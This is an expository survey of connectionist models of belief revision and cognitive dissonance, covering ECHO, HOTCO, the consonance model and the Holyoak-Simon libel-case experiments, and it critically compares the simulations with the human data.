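The new theory is more coherent once it explains five observations, but accepting it without changing any other claim would violate its contradiction with the old theory and its links to its own rejected auxiliary claims, which would together lower coherence by 7. Someone who revises one claim at a time therefore does not accept the new theory until it explains eight observations. Even then, that person accepts the new theory and its auxiliary claims without giving up the old theory, which gives a coherence of 16. The best division has a coherence of 17, but reaching it requires dropping the old theory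 and both of its auxiliary claims in a single step.

Conversely, with four observations on the old side, a person who starts from the new theory keeps it even if it loses every observation that supported it. So if people revise their beliefs locally, the history of those beliefs matters, and a conversion may require them to reconsider several claims together.

The historical examples can't show whether people reason this way. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that limits of attention and memory may lead people to use local methods that miss the most coherent view. One procedure they describe considers the elements in order and never revises a decision, so the result depends on which hypothesis comes first. Experiments on ECHO have mostly measured how confident people are. In *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, Ranney and Thagard (1988) applied the theory to people's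 reasoning about physics. According to *Protocol Modeling, Bifurcation/Bootstrapping, And Convince Me* (Ranney and Schank, 1995), researchers first used ECHO to model what people had already said aloud as they reasoned, and later to predict how believable people would find statements in a text. A good match between people's confidence and ECHO's activations supports the way ECHO combines evidence, but it does not show that beliefs change suddenly.

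### The framework that cannot shift

In *New science for old* (1989), Bruce Mangan and Stephen Palmer objected that ECHO leaves out what makes a scientific revolution revolutionary. They refer to Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which works within an accepted framework or "paradigm", and revolutions, which replace the framework. Such a revolution changes what counts as an explanation. For example, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by its tendency to move to its natural place. After Galileo, physicists stopped accepting such explanations and looked for mathematical predictions instead.

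In ECHO, the principles of explanation create the network's links, and nothing that happens in the network can change those principles. Mangan and Palmer conclude that ECHO resembles normal science, with a paradigm that cannot shift. They propose an alternative in which each principle is itself a unit that turns the corresponding links on or off. For example, an analogy could support a hypothesis only if the analogy unit were active. The network would also learn from experience which kinds of explanation are useful, and these small changes might occasionally add up to a paradigm shift. They presented the idea only as a sketch.

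ECHO settles into a stable state but does not learn, and Mangan and Palmer want a model that does both. Thagard's revision of the theory supports their point in one respect. He noticed that scientists treat compatible explanations as rivals, and he added the principle of competition by hand. ECHO could not have learned this principle.

The objection matters less if ECHO has a narrower purpose. In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), Thagard treats the invention and reorganization of concepts separately and uses ECHO to explain why scientists accept a new system of concepts once they have it. This separation is reasonable, but it means that ECHO represents the end of the chemical revolution. By 1783 Lavoisier had worked out the oxygen theory, decided which facts mattered and stated what each side could explain. The program evaluates that argument, but it does not describe how chemists came to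 see weight as important, or how a chemist who had believed in phlogiston for decades came to consider the alternative.

### Probability instead of coherence

Many philosophers would model the same disputes with probabilities. In *Particles and Waves* (1991), Peter Achinstein argued that supporters of the wave theory reasoned probabilistically. They assumed that light was either a wave or a stream of particles, showed that the particle theory needed improbable extra hypotheses, and concluded that the wave theory was probably true. Achinstein objected that coherence was vague and that a hypothesis needs independent support, not just explanatory power.

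Eliasmith and Thagard answer the first objection with the mathematical definition of coherence. To the second, they reply that Achinstein gives no historical evidence that anyone had independently shown that light must be a wave or a particle. Scientists compared these two theories because they were the only ones with a record of successful explanations. Eliasmith and Thagard also quote Thomas Young, a leading supporter of the wave theory, who praised principles that reduce many different phenomena to "coherent and universal laws".

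Their main argument is that probabilistic models are less practical because someone has to supply many probabilities, whereas ECHO uses the same default weights for everything. A full probabilistic model of the 31 propositions about light needs more than two billion probabilities. The type of network Judea Pearl developed needs 184, because it assumes that many propositions do not directly affect each other. For the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, which has 143 propositions, Thagard counted 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could supply only 469. Pearl's networks also do not allow loops in which propositions affect each other, so they have difficulty representing hypotheses that support one another.

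The large numbers make this argument look stronger than it is. Exact calculation is hard in general for both approaches. ECHO is fast because it accepts approximate answers, and a probabilist can do the same. Thagard notes that Pearl found simplified models that avoid many of the numbers. ECHO's default weights are also assumptions, since they treat every observation as equally important. Thagard accepts that ECHO can be seen as an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning, but he and Eliasmith reject judging it by that standard. They argue that people are poor at reasoning with probabilities, so coherence is the more realistic account of how scientists think.

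The two approaches also differ in how sudden the change is. Suppose that in the small example each observation is three times as likely if the theory that explains it is true. When the old theory explains four observations and the new one three, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the old theory, so its probability is 75%. After the two new observations, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the new theory, and the old theory's probability is 25%. This is a moderate change in confidence, but in the coherence calculation all six claims switch between accepted and rejected. Part of the sudden change in the coherence model therefore comes from requiring every claim to be either accepted or rejected. ECHO's graded activations soften this requirement, but historians who know only which theory a chemist defended would see a reversal in both cases.

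### Emotional coherence and climate change

Thagard later added emotions to the theory. His program HOTCO, short for "hot coherence", gives each element an emotional value, or valence, as well as an activation. Valence starts at a special unit connected to things the person likes or dislikes and spreads through the links in the same way as activation. In one version of the program, valences also affect which beliefs the person accepts, so wanting a claim to be true can make up for weak evidence.

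In *Changing Minds About Climate Change* (2011), Thagard and the biologist Scott Findlay used ECHO to model why most scientists came to accept that human activity is warming the planet, and HOTCO to model why some people still resist this conclusion. In their account, political and economic goals bias how these people evaluate the evidence. Someone who strongly values limited government, for example, may reject the idea that humans cause climate change because accepting it would strengthen the case for new regulation.

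Suppose the new theory in the small example threatens one of the person's goals, which adds a negative constraint of weight 2 between the theory and the goal. The goal always stays accepted, so rejecting the new theory now has a coherence of 15 instead of 13. Accepting it has a coherence of only 14 with five observations, so the new theory now wins only once it explains seven. More evidence can therefore still change the person's mind, and so can removing the threat. If the person learns of a response to climate change that doesn't conflict with the goal, the added constraint disappears and the new theory wins with the original five observations.

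Like the outside push in the attitude network, the goal moves the point at which the verdict changes but does not by itself make the change sudden or dependent on history. The simulations show that a conflict between evidence and values could produce resistance to a scientific conclusion. However, Thagard and Findlay chose the goals and their strengths, so the simulations cannot show how much of real people's resistance comes from this conflict. Finding that out would require measuring people's values and beliefs separately and checking whether changing the perceived threat alters their judgment of the same evidence.

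## Forbidden toys, free choice and value rankings: models of cognitive dissonance

ECHO starts from a neutral state and determines which claims to accept. Experiments on cognitive dissonance start after a person has done something that does not fit their beliefs. The act cannot be undone, so the beliefs have to adjust to it. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, modelled this adjustment as the settling of a network. Their consonance model covers insufficient-justification experiments, in which people act against their inclinations for little apparent reason, and free-choice experiments, in which they choose between two things and then rate both again.

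### The consonance model

The model represents each cognition with two units, one for its positive side and one for its negative side. A child's liking for a toy is the activation of the positive unit minus that of the negative one, so the child can like and dislike the toy at the same time. Activations range from 0 to 1. The two units of a pair inhibit each other, and links between pairs represent the implications a person sees between cognitions.

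The consonance of the whole network is

consonance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the link between units i and j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations. The sum counts each pair twice, so with symmetrical links consonance is the attitude network's energy, without outside information, multiplied by −2. Dissonance is the negative of consonance divided by the number of links between cognitions, a close relative of the dissonance that Dalege and van der Does calculated from survey answers.

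In each cycle, the program picks units at random and updates them one at a time:

net = resist × Σ (link × activation of the unit at its other end)

The activation then changes by ECHO's rule without the decay. The size of the net input is the fraction of the remaining distance that the activation moves, toward 1 if the input is positive and toward 0 if it is negative. In place of decay, each unit has a negative link to itself, called the cap. It keeps activations moderate, to reflect that the events in most experiments matter little to the participants.

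The main addition is the resistance parameter, *resist*. Despite its name, a larger value makes a unit change more easily. Feelings get a high value. Acts and known facts get 0.01, so they barely move while the feelings adjust. Only activations change, not the links.

In *A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena*, Shultz and Lepper (1992) start their network in the conflict that the experiment creates. They do not start all units at zero, as ECHO does, because a network that starts there gradually becomes more consonant and never shows dissonance. They also vary the links at random, which makes some links stronger in one direction than the other and removes Hopfield's guarantee that the network will settle. They accept this for the sake of psychological realism.

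### A forbidden toy

In an experiment that Jonathan Freedman published in 1965, an adult showed children an attractive robot and told them not to play with it. Some children heard a mild threat and others a severe one. The adult then either left the room or stayed, and none of the children touched the robot. About five weeks later, the children could play with it freely. Among those who had been left alone, children who had heard the mild threat played with it less than children who had heard the severe one. When the adult had stayed, the severity of the threat made no such difference.

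According to dissonance theory, a severe threat or a watching adult gives a child a good reason for not playing with the robot. A child who obeyed a mild threat while alone lacks such a reason and can remove the conflict by deciding that the robot was not much fun.

In the 1992 network, liking for the toy has positive links to playing and to threat, because it takes a bigger threat to keep a child from a more attractive toy. The link between playing and threat is negative. Liking starts at 0.5, playing at −0.5, and the threat at 0.1 if mild and 0.5 if severe. Liking has a *resist* value of 0.7. The links have random strengths between 0.8 and 1, and the cap is −0.8.

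This example sets every link to its average strength, 0.9, and holds threat and playing constant. Under the mild threat, the positive liking unit receives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the threat and −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.40 from its own cap. The sum is −0.31, which *resist* reduces to −0.217, and the unit's activation falls from 0.5 to 0.39. The negative liking unit receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the child not playing and −0.9 × 0.39 = −0.35 from the positive unit, so it rises from 0 to 0.07. After five cycles the positive unit is at 0.16 and the negative one at 0.32. The positive unit ends at 0 and the negative one at 0.56, so the child now dislikes the toy.

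Under the severe threat, the positive unit receives 0.45 from the threat, the same amount that the negative unit receives from not playing. The positive unit's activation therefore stays higher, as it was at the start. To represent a watching adult, Shultz and Lepper remove the link between liking and playing and raise the threats to 0.55 and 0.75. The table shows the final level of liking.

| | Mild threat | Severe threat |
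|---|---|---|
| Adult left the room | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| Adult stayed | +0.62 | +0.84 |

Shultz and Lepper ran ten networks in each condition, with random variation, and got the same pattern. The mild threat reduced liking more than the severe one, and the difference was much larger when the adult had left. They report an F value of 169 for this interaction, but that number mostly reflects how little random variation they gave the networks, and it does not measure how closely the simulation matches the children.

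The match is also indirect, because the network's output represents a feeling at the end of the session, while Freedman recorded what children did weeks later. His experiment is small and old and appears to have no large modern replication.

### Essays against one's own opinion

The most common insufficient-justification experiment asks people to argue for something they oppose. In *Arousal as a Necessary Condition for Attitude Change Following Forced Compliance*, Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) had students write essays supporting a pardon for former President Richard Nixon, which nearly all of them opposed. Some students felt free to refuse and others did not. All had taken a pill they believed was a placebo, but some had been given a sedative and others an amphetamine.

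Students given the real placebo rated the pardon at about 15 on a 31-point scale if they had a choice and about 8 if they did not. With the sedative, both groups rated it at 8 or 9. The amphetamine raised the ratings to about 20 with a choice and 14 without.

Shultz and Lepper, in *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, reproduced this with two cognitions. The attitude starts at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5. The link between them is 0.5 for students with a choice and 0.1 for the others. By this time the researchers had revised the default settings, so that the cap was −0.5 and every positive unit had a negative link to the opposite side of a cognition that supports it. With these settings, the attitude approaches

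2 × link × essay

This is +0.5 with a choice and +0.1 without one. Without a choice, the attitude changes slowly and is still about neutral after 30 cycles. To represent the drugs, the researchers multiplied the links and starting activations by 0.5 for the sedative and 1.5 for the amphetamine. The simulated attitudes followed the human pattern.

Shultz and Lepper (2000) used the same multiplier to model a different effect in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*. Claude Steele had found that students changed their attitudes less after writing an essay if they had first filled in a questionnaire about values that mattered to them. Halving the network's activity reproduced this effect.

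Activity in the consonance model plays a similar role to attention in the attitude network, because both strengthen the pressure towards consistency. But while attention helps an attitude withstand outside information, activity makes the attitude change, because the essay is already written and only the attitude can adjust to fit it.

The evidence for the effect of choice has since weakened considerably. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of a standard version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after hearing that they were free to refuse, a second group wrote it with little choice, and a third wrote a neutral essay. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the first two groups. Participants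 who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had argued for than those who wrote the neutral essay.

This matters for the consonance model because the link of 0.5 or 0.1 represents the difference that produced no effect. With the same link in both conditions, the model would fit the new data but no longer explain why choice should matter. A simpler explanation for the remaining effect is that people who think up arguments for a position find some of them convincing. Supporters of dissonance theory can reply, perhaps correctly, that reading an instruction about freedom does not make students feel responsible, but the classic experiments relied on similar instructions.

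Dissonance theory has also lost its best-known case study. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, described a small group around Dorothy Martin that expected a flood to destroy much of the world in December 1954 and flying saucers to rescue the believers. According to the book, when the prophecy failed, the group believed more firmly and began seeking converts. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the date, that it soon dissolved, and that the researchers had interfered with its members and knew their account was wrong. Martin went on to a long career as a spiritual teacher, so it is harder to say which beliefs she gave up. Kelly's findings do not affect the laboratory experiments, but the case can no longer serve as evidence that people hold a belief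 more firmly after it is contradicted.

### Choosing between two appliances

Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. He asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He falsely promised each woman one of them as payment. Most chose between two products, which Brehm had picked so that their ratings were either close together or further apart. To make the promise convincing, he put the chosen product with the woman's belongings before he asked for new ratings. Some participants first read invented research reports on the two products.

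Brehm corrected the changes for the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle. The table shows his corrected results beside the resting points of the 1992 network, calculated with average links. The network's numbers run from −1 to 1, so only the patterns can be compared.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brehm, no reports, close ratings | +0.26 | −0.66 |
| Brehm, no reports, distant ratings | +0.38 | −0.24 |
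| Brehm, with reports, close ratings | +0.38 | −0.41 |
| Brehm, with reports, distant ratings | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Network, close ratings | +0.29 | −0.40 |
| Network, distant ratings | +0.29 | −0.10 |

Brehm promised some women a particular product without giving them a choice. On average, their rating of it did not change, so the belief that they owned it does not explain the increase. The gap between the ratings of the two products widened more after a close choice, as Festinger's theory predicts, but the difference between close and distant choices was significant only among women who had read the reports.

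The network has three cognitions: liking for the chosen product, liking for the rejected one, and the decision. The decision starts at 0.7 and hardly changes. It supports the chosen product, raising its rating from 0.5 towards 0.79, and opposes the rejected one, lowering its rating towards 0. The rejected product's rating starts at 0.4 after a close choice and at 0.1 after a distant one, so it has further to fall when the choice is close.

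Shultz and Lepper argue that the model fits better than dissonance theory, which predicts a wider gap but not which product's rating will change more. Brehm's data support their argument for women who read no reports, whose rating of the rejected product changed two and a half times as much as their rating of the chosen one. Among women who read reports, the corrected changes were almost equal.

The calculation also yields a new prediction: the rating that starts further from its endpoint changes more, because the endpoints do not depend on the starting ratings. The larger change is a fall in the rejected product's rating if both products were attractive, and a rise in the chosen product's rating if both were unattractive. For example, if the chosen product starts at 0.2 and the rejected one at 0.1, their ratings change by +0.59 and −0.10.

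Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999), in *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited*, tested this with 13-year-olds choosing between posters. After a difficult choice between posters they liked, the children rated the rejected poster much lower than before, and after a difficult choice between posters they disliked, they rated the chosen one much higher. In Comeau's report on the study, *Choosing the lesser evil*, Shultz compares the choice between disliked posters to an election in which no candidate is popular.

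A prediction made in advance and then confirmed is better evidence than a fit to old data. However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, an effect for which Brehm corrected, and this would push the results in the same direction. It raises both ratings in a disliked pair and lowers both in a liked pair. If choosing also raised the chosen poster's rating and lowered the rejected poster's by the same amount, the chosen poster would change most in a disliked pair and the rejected poster would change most in a liked pair.

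### When a choice only reveals a preference

Five decades of free-choice experiments had a more basic problem. In a 2010 paper, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items can widen even if choosing doesn't change preferences, because a choice also reveals what the person already preferred. A preprint version is titled *Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*.

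Suppose a woman rates two posters 5. Her ratings are imprecise, and her true liking for each poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Half the time she likes one more than the other, and she chooses the 6. When she rates them again more accurately, the chosen poster's rating rises by one point and the rejected one's falls by one. If she likes them equally, her new ratings are equal too. On average, the gap between her ratings widens by one point, although her feelings never changed.

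In Brehm's data, women's repeated ratings of products that were not part of the choice correlated at 0.95 and 0.89, which suggests the ratings were fairly precise. Yet 48 women chose the product they had rated lower. Brehm excluded them and reported that the exclusion could not account for his main results. Including them would not remove the problem, though, because every choice gives information about what the woman really preferred.

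Chen and Risen tested their argument by having participants rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the item participants later chose and the one they later rejected still widened from the first rating to the second, so the choice could not have caused the widening.

The remedy is to compare this order with the usual one, in which the choice comes between the two ratings, and count only the extra widening. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants whose designs avoided the artefact, and found a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Blind choices also avoid the problem, because people cannot express a preference between things they cannot see. In one such experiment with 200 young children, those aged 26 to 36 months afterwards liked a toy they had blindly chosen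 more than a neutral toy, and liked one they had blindly rejected less than a neutral toy.

Choosing therefore does seem to change preferences, though less than the older studies suggested. This doesn't show that dissonance causes the change. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* points out that the change is also predicted by Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they like by observing what they chose and need not feel any tension. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, describe a long debate over the cause and examine the possibility that people revise their valuations while still deliberating. The rate-choose-rate design cannot distinguish a change during deliberation from one after the decision.

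### Storing the change

In the consonance model, settling changes only the activations and leaves the links as they were. The activations disappear when the child in Freedman's experiment leaves the room and thinks of something else, so nothing in the network would make the child avoid the robot five weeks later.

Frank Van Overwalle and Karen Jordens proposed a learning model in 2002 to solve this problem. Jordens and Van Overwalle (2005), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Affect*, describe it and test some of its predictions. Input units represent the situation, such as the essay topic, the payment and any pressure to write. Output units represent what the person does and feels. The attitude is the average of two links, one from the topic to writing and one from the topic to feeling. Dissonance is the error between what the network predicts and what happens. The learning rule, called the delta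 rule, changes each link in proportion to the error:

change in link = learning rate × error × input

Their example is an experiment that Linder, Cooper and Jones published in 1967. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, freely or under pressure, for high or low pay. After the network has learned from a simulated past, the links to writing and feeling are 0.30 and −0.10 for the topic, 0.57 and 0.35 for pay, and 0.48 and −0.75 for pressure. High pay counts as 1 and low pay as 0.2. The last column of the table shows the average of the two errors before the learning rate scales it down.

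| | Writing: predicted, actual | Feeling: predicted, actual | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, low pay | 0.41, 1 | −0.03, 0 | +0.31 |
| Free, high pay | 0.87, 1 | +0.25, 0 | −0.06 |
| Pressure, low pay | 0.89, 1 | −0.78, −1 | −0.06 |
| Pressure, high pay | 1.35, 1 | −0.50, 0 | +0.08 |

When people choose freely to write, low pay changes their attitude more than high pay does, because the network did not predict that anyone would write for so little. When they are pressured to write, high pay changes it more, because the experience is less unpleasant than predicted. Linder and colleagues found both patterns. Dissonance theory explains the first, but the second previously required a separate theory of reward.

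The model also predicts that mood affects people's attitudes. Jordens and Van Overwalle found that a negative mood made people like a chosen poster less. Opposite moods also cancelled the effect of pay on people who wrote under pressure. But a bad mood may lower ratings of almost anything, so these results do not show that the model's mechanism is the cause.

Read and Monroe (2007), in *Modeling Cognitive Dissonance Using a Recurrent Neural Network Model with Learning*, object that this network does not compute feelings itself, so the modellers have to supply them in the training data. Its links run only from the situation to the response, so it cannot derive an attitude from an unexpected act.

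Read and Monroe's network has links in both directions between feelings and acts. They give it only what the person did. The network settles once to predict the act and once with the actual act imposed, and then the learning rule changes the links to bring the first settled state closer to the second. The model thus combines settling and learning, as the Learning Ising Attitude Model later did for attitudes in general.

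They applied it to the experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in which people were paid $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a very boring task was interesting. In the original study, those paid $1 rated the task's enjoyability at +1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for people who had not lied. After five presentations of the $1 lie, the network's positive evaluation of the task had risen from 0.26 to 0.34 and its negative evaluation had fallen from 0.72 to 0.66. The network now predicted the statement that the task was interesting, but its evaluation of the task was still more negative than positive, unlike that of the people paid $1.

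The simulation of the forbidden toy is less successful than Read and Monroe say. They write that after the mild threat the network predicted that the child would do something else rather than play with the robot. But their table shows an activation of 0.675 for playing and 0.284 for not playing, so the network still predicted that the child would play. Liking for the toy fell only from 0.72 to 0.64. The change was in the right direction, and more repetitions might have altered the outcome, but this slight loss of interest is smaller than the one the model needed to explain.

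### Showing people a conflict among their values

The best-known evidence that a brief conflict can have lasting effects comes from studies of values by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971) describes sessions in which students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by personal importance. The students then saw the average ranking of earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. Rokeach suggested that this meant students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations had ranked equality much higher than opponents. Finally, he asked how satisfied they were with their own rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

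Fifteen to seventeen months later, students who had attended the session ranked equality about 2.7 places higher than they had at first, compared with 0.3 places higher in the control group. They ranked freedom about 1.6 places higher, compared with 0.2 in the control group. Months after the session, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organization, invited the students by letter to join. Of the 366 students, 53 joined, 39 from the session group and 14 from the control group.

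The membership figures are the strongest evidence. Students could easily work out which ranking Rokeach preferred, and might have given it to please him. They had less reason to connect a letter from another organization with the experiment, and joining cost money.

Rokeach and his colleagues later tried the method in a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*, which they broadcast in 1979 in one part of eastern Washington State but not in a comparable area. They reported that people who watched it without interruption gave more to related causes afterwards. This evidence is weaker because viewers chose whether to watch. In *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube, Mayton and Ball-Rokeach (1994) reviewed the research on self-confrontation and concluded that the method can change all three. Their review was not independent, because Sandra Ball-Rokeach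 had worked on the television study. There seems to be no large preregistered replication of the effect after a year.

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports a more recent experiment that is more informative about how values are connected. It used a similar confrontation to change the importance of one set of values. Compatible values also became more important, opposing ones became less important, and unrelated ones stayed the same, as we would expect if values are linked. Rokeach's numbers are harder to interpret because when one value moves up a ranking, others must move down whether or not they conflict with it. That effect does not by itself explain the pattern in the 2009 experiment.

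Rokeach thought that the session worked by making people dissatisfied with themselves. But the session also gave them information about their peers and an authority's interpretation of it, and either could have changed their rankings without any inner conflict. The average change also doesn't show how individual students changed. Equality would rise by an average of 2.7 places if every student moved it up by that much, or if a quarter of them moved it up by about 11 places and the rest did not move it at all, which would look more like a set of sudden conversions.

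### Jumps or gradual adjustment

In most of these models, the change is gradual and has one possible endpoint. With the revised settings, the consonance model's attitude after an essay is proportional to the strength of the link. Free choice behaves the same way, and the ratings end in the same place whatever their starting point. This happens because the decision or the essay stays fixed, and the feelings adjust to it as constant outside information. A network with a single endpoint has no hysteresis.

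The forbidden toy is an exception, but only in the 1992 version. When the adult has left the room, liking for the toy ends at +0.56 for a threat of 0.5 and at +0.51 for a threat of 0.45. Once the threat drops below about 0.44, liking ends at −0.56. A child who already dislikes the toy keeps disliking it until the threat exceeds about 0.56. Both feelings are therefore stable between these two thresholds, a narrow range that includes the severe threat of 0.5.

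This happens because the two liking units inhibit each other (0.9) more strongly than each inhibits itself (0.8), and because the threat supports one unit while the child's obedience supports the other. With the revised settings, anything that supports one unit also opposes the other, so only one of them can be active for long. Liking then settles at the threat minus 0.5, so it rises linearly with the threat. A severe threat leaves the child neutral and a mild one leaves liking at −0.4. In both versions a mild threat reduces liking more than a severe one, but the versions differ in whether the change can be sudden. Freedman used only two levels of threat, so his data can't be used to choose between them. An experiment with many levels could test whether children's liking falls steadily or splits into two groups.

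Resistance also limits what these models can be used to show. In the 1992 network, liking and playing support each other more strongly than the cap restrains them. If acts could change as easily as feelings, and no threat were present, the network would have two stable patterns: the child likes the toy and plays with it, or does neither. Shultz and Lepper's setting of 0.01 for acts is reasonable for an experiment that lasts an hour. Over months or years, people can also stop doing what conflicts with their beliefs, as Festinger's smoker does by quitting, and a model of such changes would have to let both acts and beliefs change.

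## A court case and the Gulf War: opinions that shift together

The dissonance experiments track only one or two feelings. To test whether a change in one opinion spreads to others, even logically unrelated ones, researchers must measure a set of opinions in the same people before and after something disturbs those opinions. The psychologist Keith Holyoak did this with students' attitudes to the Gulf War, and he and the legal scholar Dan Simon later did it with an invented lawsuit.

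### Twelve arguments and a verdict

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to act as judges in a libel case. A software company called Quest was suing an investor, Jack Smith, for writing on an Internet bulletin board that the company was a sham and its situation hopeless. Quest's share price then fell by 35%, its creditors demanded their money, and it went bankrupt a month before it was due to launch a promising product it had developed in secret.

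Each side makes six arguments, which form six points of dispute:

- whether Smith's message was well-founded
- whether it caused the collapse
- whether he acted out of spite or to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying the managers first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

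Before the students had heard of Quest, they rated the same points as separate questions about unnamed companies and general policy, on a scale from −5 to 5. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings into a score that is positive if the student favours Quest's side. The table shows the average scores in this experiment and in a smaller one, in which 19 students read the case a week after the first ratings.

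| | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, decided for Quest | +0.37 | +1.42 |
| First experiment, decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Second experiment, decided for Quest | −0.34 | +0.94 |
| Second experiment, decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

The case was ambiguous. Of the 48 students in the main analysis of the first experiment, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet 75% chose one of the two highest confidence levels for their verdict, and only 5% one of the two lowest.

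The correlations show a broader change than the shift in the averages, which a single persuasive argument, different for each student, could have produced. Before the case, only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive. Afterwards, 20 were. For example, a student's view of whether Smith broke the company rule now went along with their view of whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper.

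The students also misremembered their first ratings. In a third experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students about half an hour later to recall those ratings. Students who had decided for Smith had started at −0.34 on average but recalled −0.81. Their ratings after the verdict predicted what they recalled slightly better than their real first ratings did. People who have changed their minds in this way may therefore report changing less than they did.

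### When the ratings moved

According to Festinger's dissonance theory, this kind of adjustment happens after the decision. To find out when it happens, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students in the first experiment to delay their verdict because another judge, whose ruling would be highly relevant, was about to decide a similar case. Meanwhile, the students stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. They then learned that the other judge was ill, gave their own verdict and rated the arguments again.

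Almost all the change had happened by the interim ratings, which did not differ significantly from the final ones. Confidence rose modestly between the two, from 3.36 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. Holyoak and Simon conclude that the growing agreement among the arguments guides the decision and is not just a justification people construct afterwards.

The students gave their interim ratings before the official verdict but after stating which side they leaned towards, so some may already have made up their minds. However, six of the 30 later switched sides without receiving any new information about the case, so at least some leanings were not firm. The main analysis leaves these six out. Three of them moved from Smith to Quest, and their ratings moved too. The three who moved from Quest to Smith gave final ratings that still favoured Quest, by about 2 points on average. Their ratings of the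 arguments therefore did not match their verdicts, though three people are too few for a conclusion.

Before the final verdict, the instructions told the students to make sure that their decision corresponded to their evaluation of the facts and arguments, which may have encouraged consistent answers. But the students who gave interim ratings did so before reading that instruction, and their ratings had already shifted.

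### How a small leaning can decide a case

Holyoak and Simon simulated one imaginary student with Co3, a variant of the ECHO program in which the network can grow as the person learns more. The first network represents the student before the case. Each argument has a link of only 0.01 or −0.01 to a unit that stands for prior knowledge, except the argument for regulating the Internet, which has a link of −0.02. With a decay rate of 0.05, most arguments settle at about +0.17 or −0.17, and the one for regulation settles at −0.28.

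Reading the case adds links to the network. Each argument now supports a verdict with a strength of 0.10 and opposes its direct rival with −0.10, while the two verdicts oppose each other with −0.20. Because the argument for regulation starts slightly lower than the others, the Quest verdict receives about 0.01 less input than the Smith verdict, which is enough to tip the network toward Smith. The Smith verdict ends at 0.92 and sends 0.092 back to every argument on its side, nine times as much as prior knowledge contributes. The student's final view of each argument therefore depends more on the verdict than on their earlier view of it.

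Regulation is the starting point because its first rating was the only one that predicted the verdict in the first experiment. Students who later decided for Quest had rated it +1.96, and the others −1.09. The difference appeared again in the third experiment. The second experiment showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

Co3 updates its units at random, so the same network sometimes reaches the opposite verdict, with the arguments reversed to match, and both patterns are attractors. Holyoak and Simon presented the simulation only as proof that such a network can produce the shifts, and did not fit it to the students' data.

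Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, argue that networks of this type revive the early consistency theories, which never produced a general account of how people form attitudes and make decisions. *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* derives coherence shifts mathematically from another network with links in both directions, and uses the same results to explain anchoring, in which a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it.

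### A good Smith and a bad Smith

In the first two experiments, the students chose their own verdicts, so the results don't show what set off the change. The third experiment manipulated the cause by giving 64 students one of two descriptions of Smith. Half read that he was a scrupulously honest watchdog who had often helped companies recover, and half read that he had three convictions for ruining companies to buy their assets cheaply. In the second group, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% in the first.

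As expected, the two groups rated Smith's motive very differently, since his character bears directly on it. On the other points, the groups' average scores were nearly the same at first, but afterwards they were +0.93 among students who had read about the bad Smith and −0.71 among the others. Simon and colleagues (2004) later described this as a shift in all the other inferences, including some unrelated to the one the experiment had changed.

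The results for individual points support this description only partly. The groups differed clearly on whether the message was well-founded, whether it caused the collapse and whether Smith broke the rule. They did not differ significantly on the newspaper analogy (p = 0.12) or on regulating speech (p = 0.28), the two points with no logical connection to Smith's character. Opinions on both shifted in the predicted direction, and groups of 32 are small enough to miss a modest effect, but the evidence of spread is strongest for the points where spread is least surprising.

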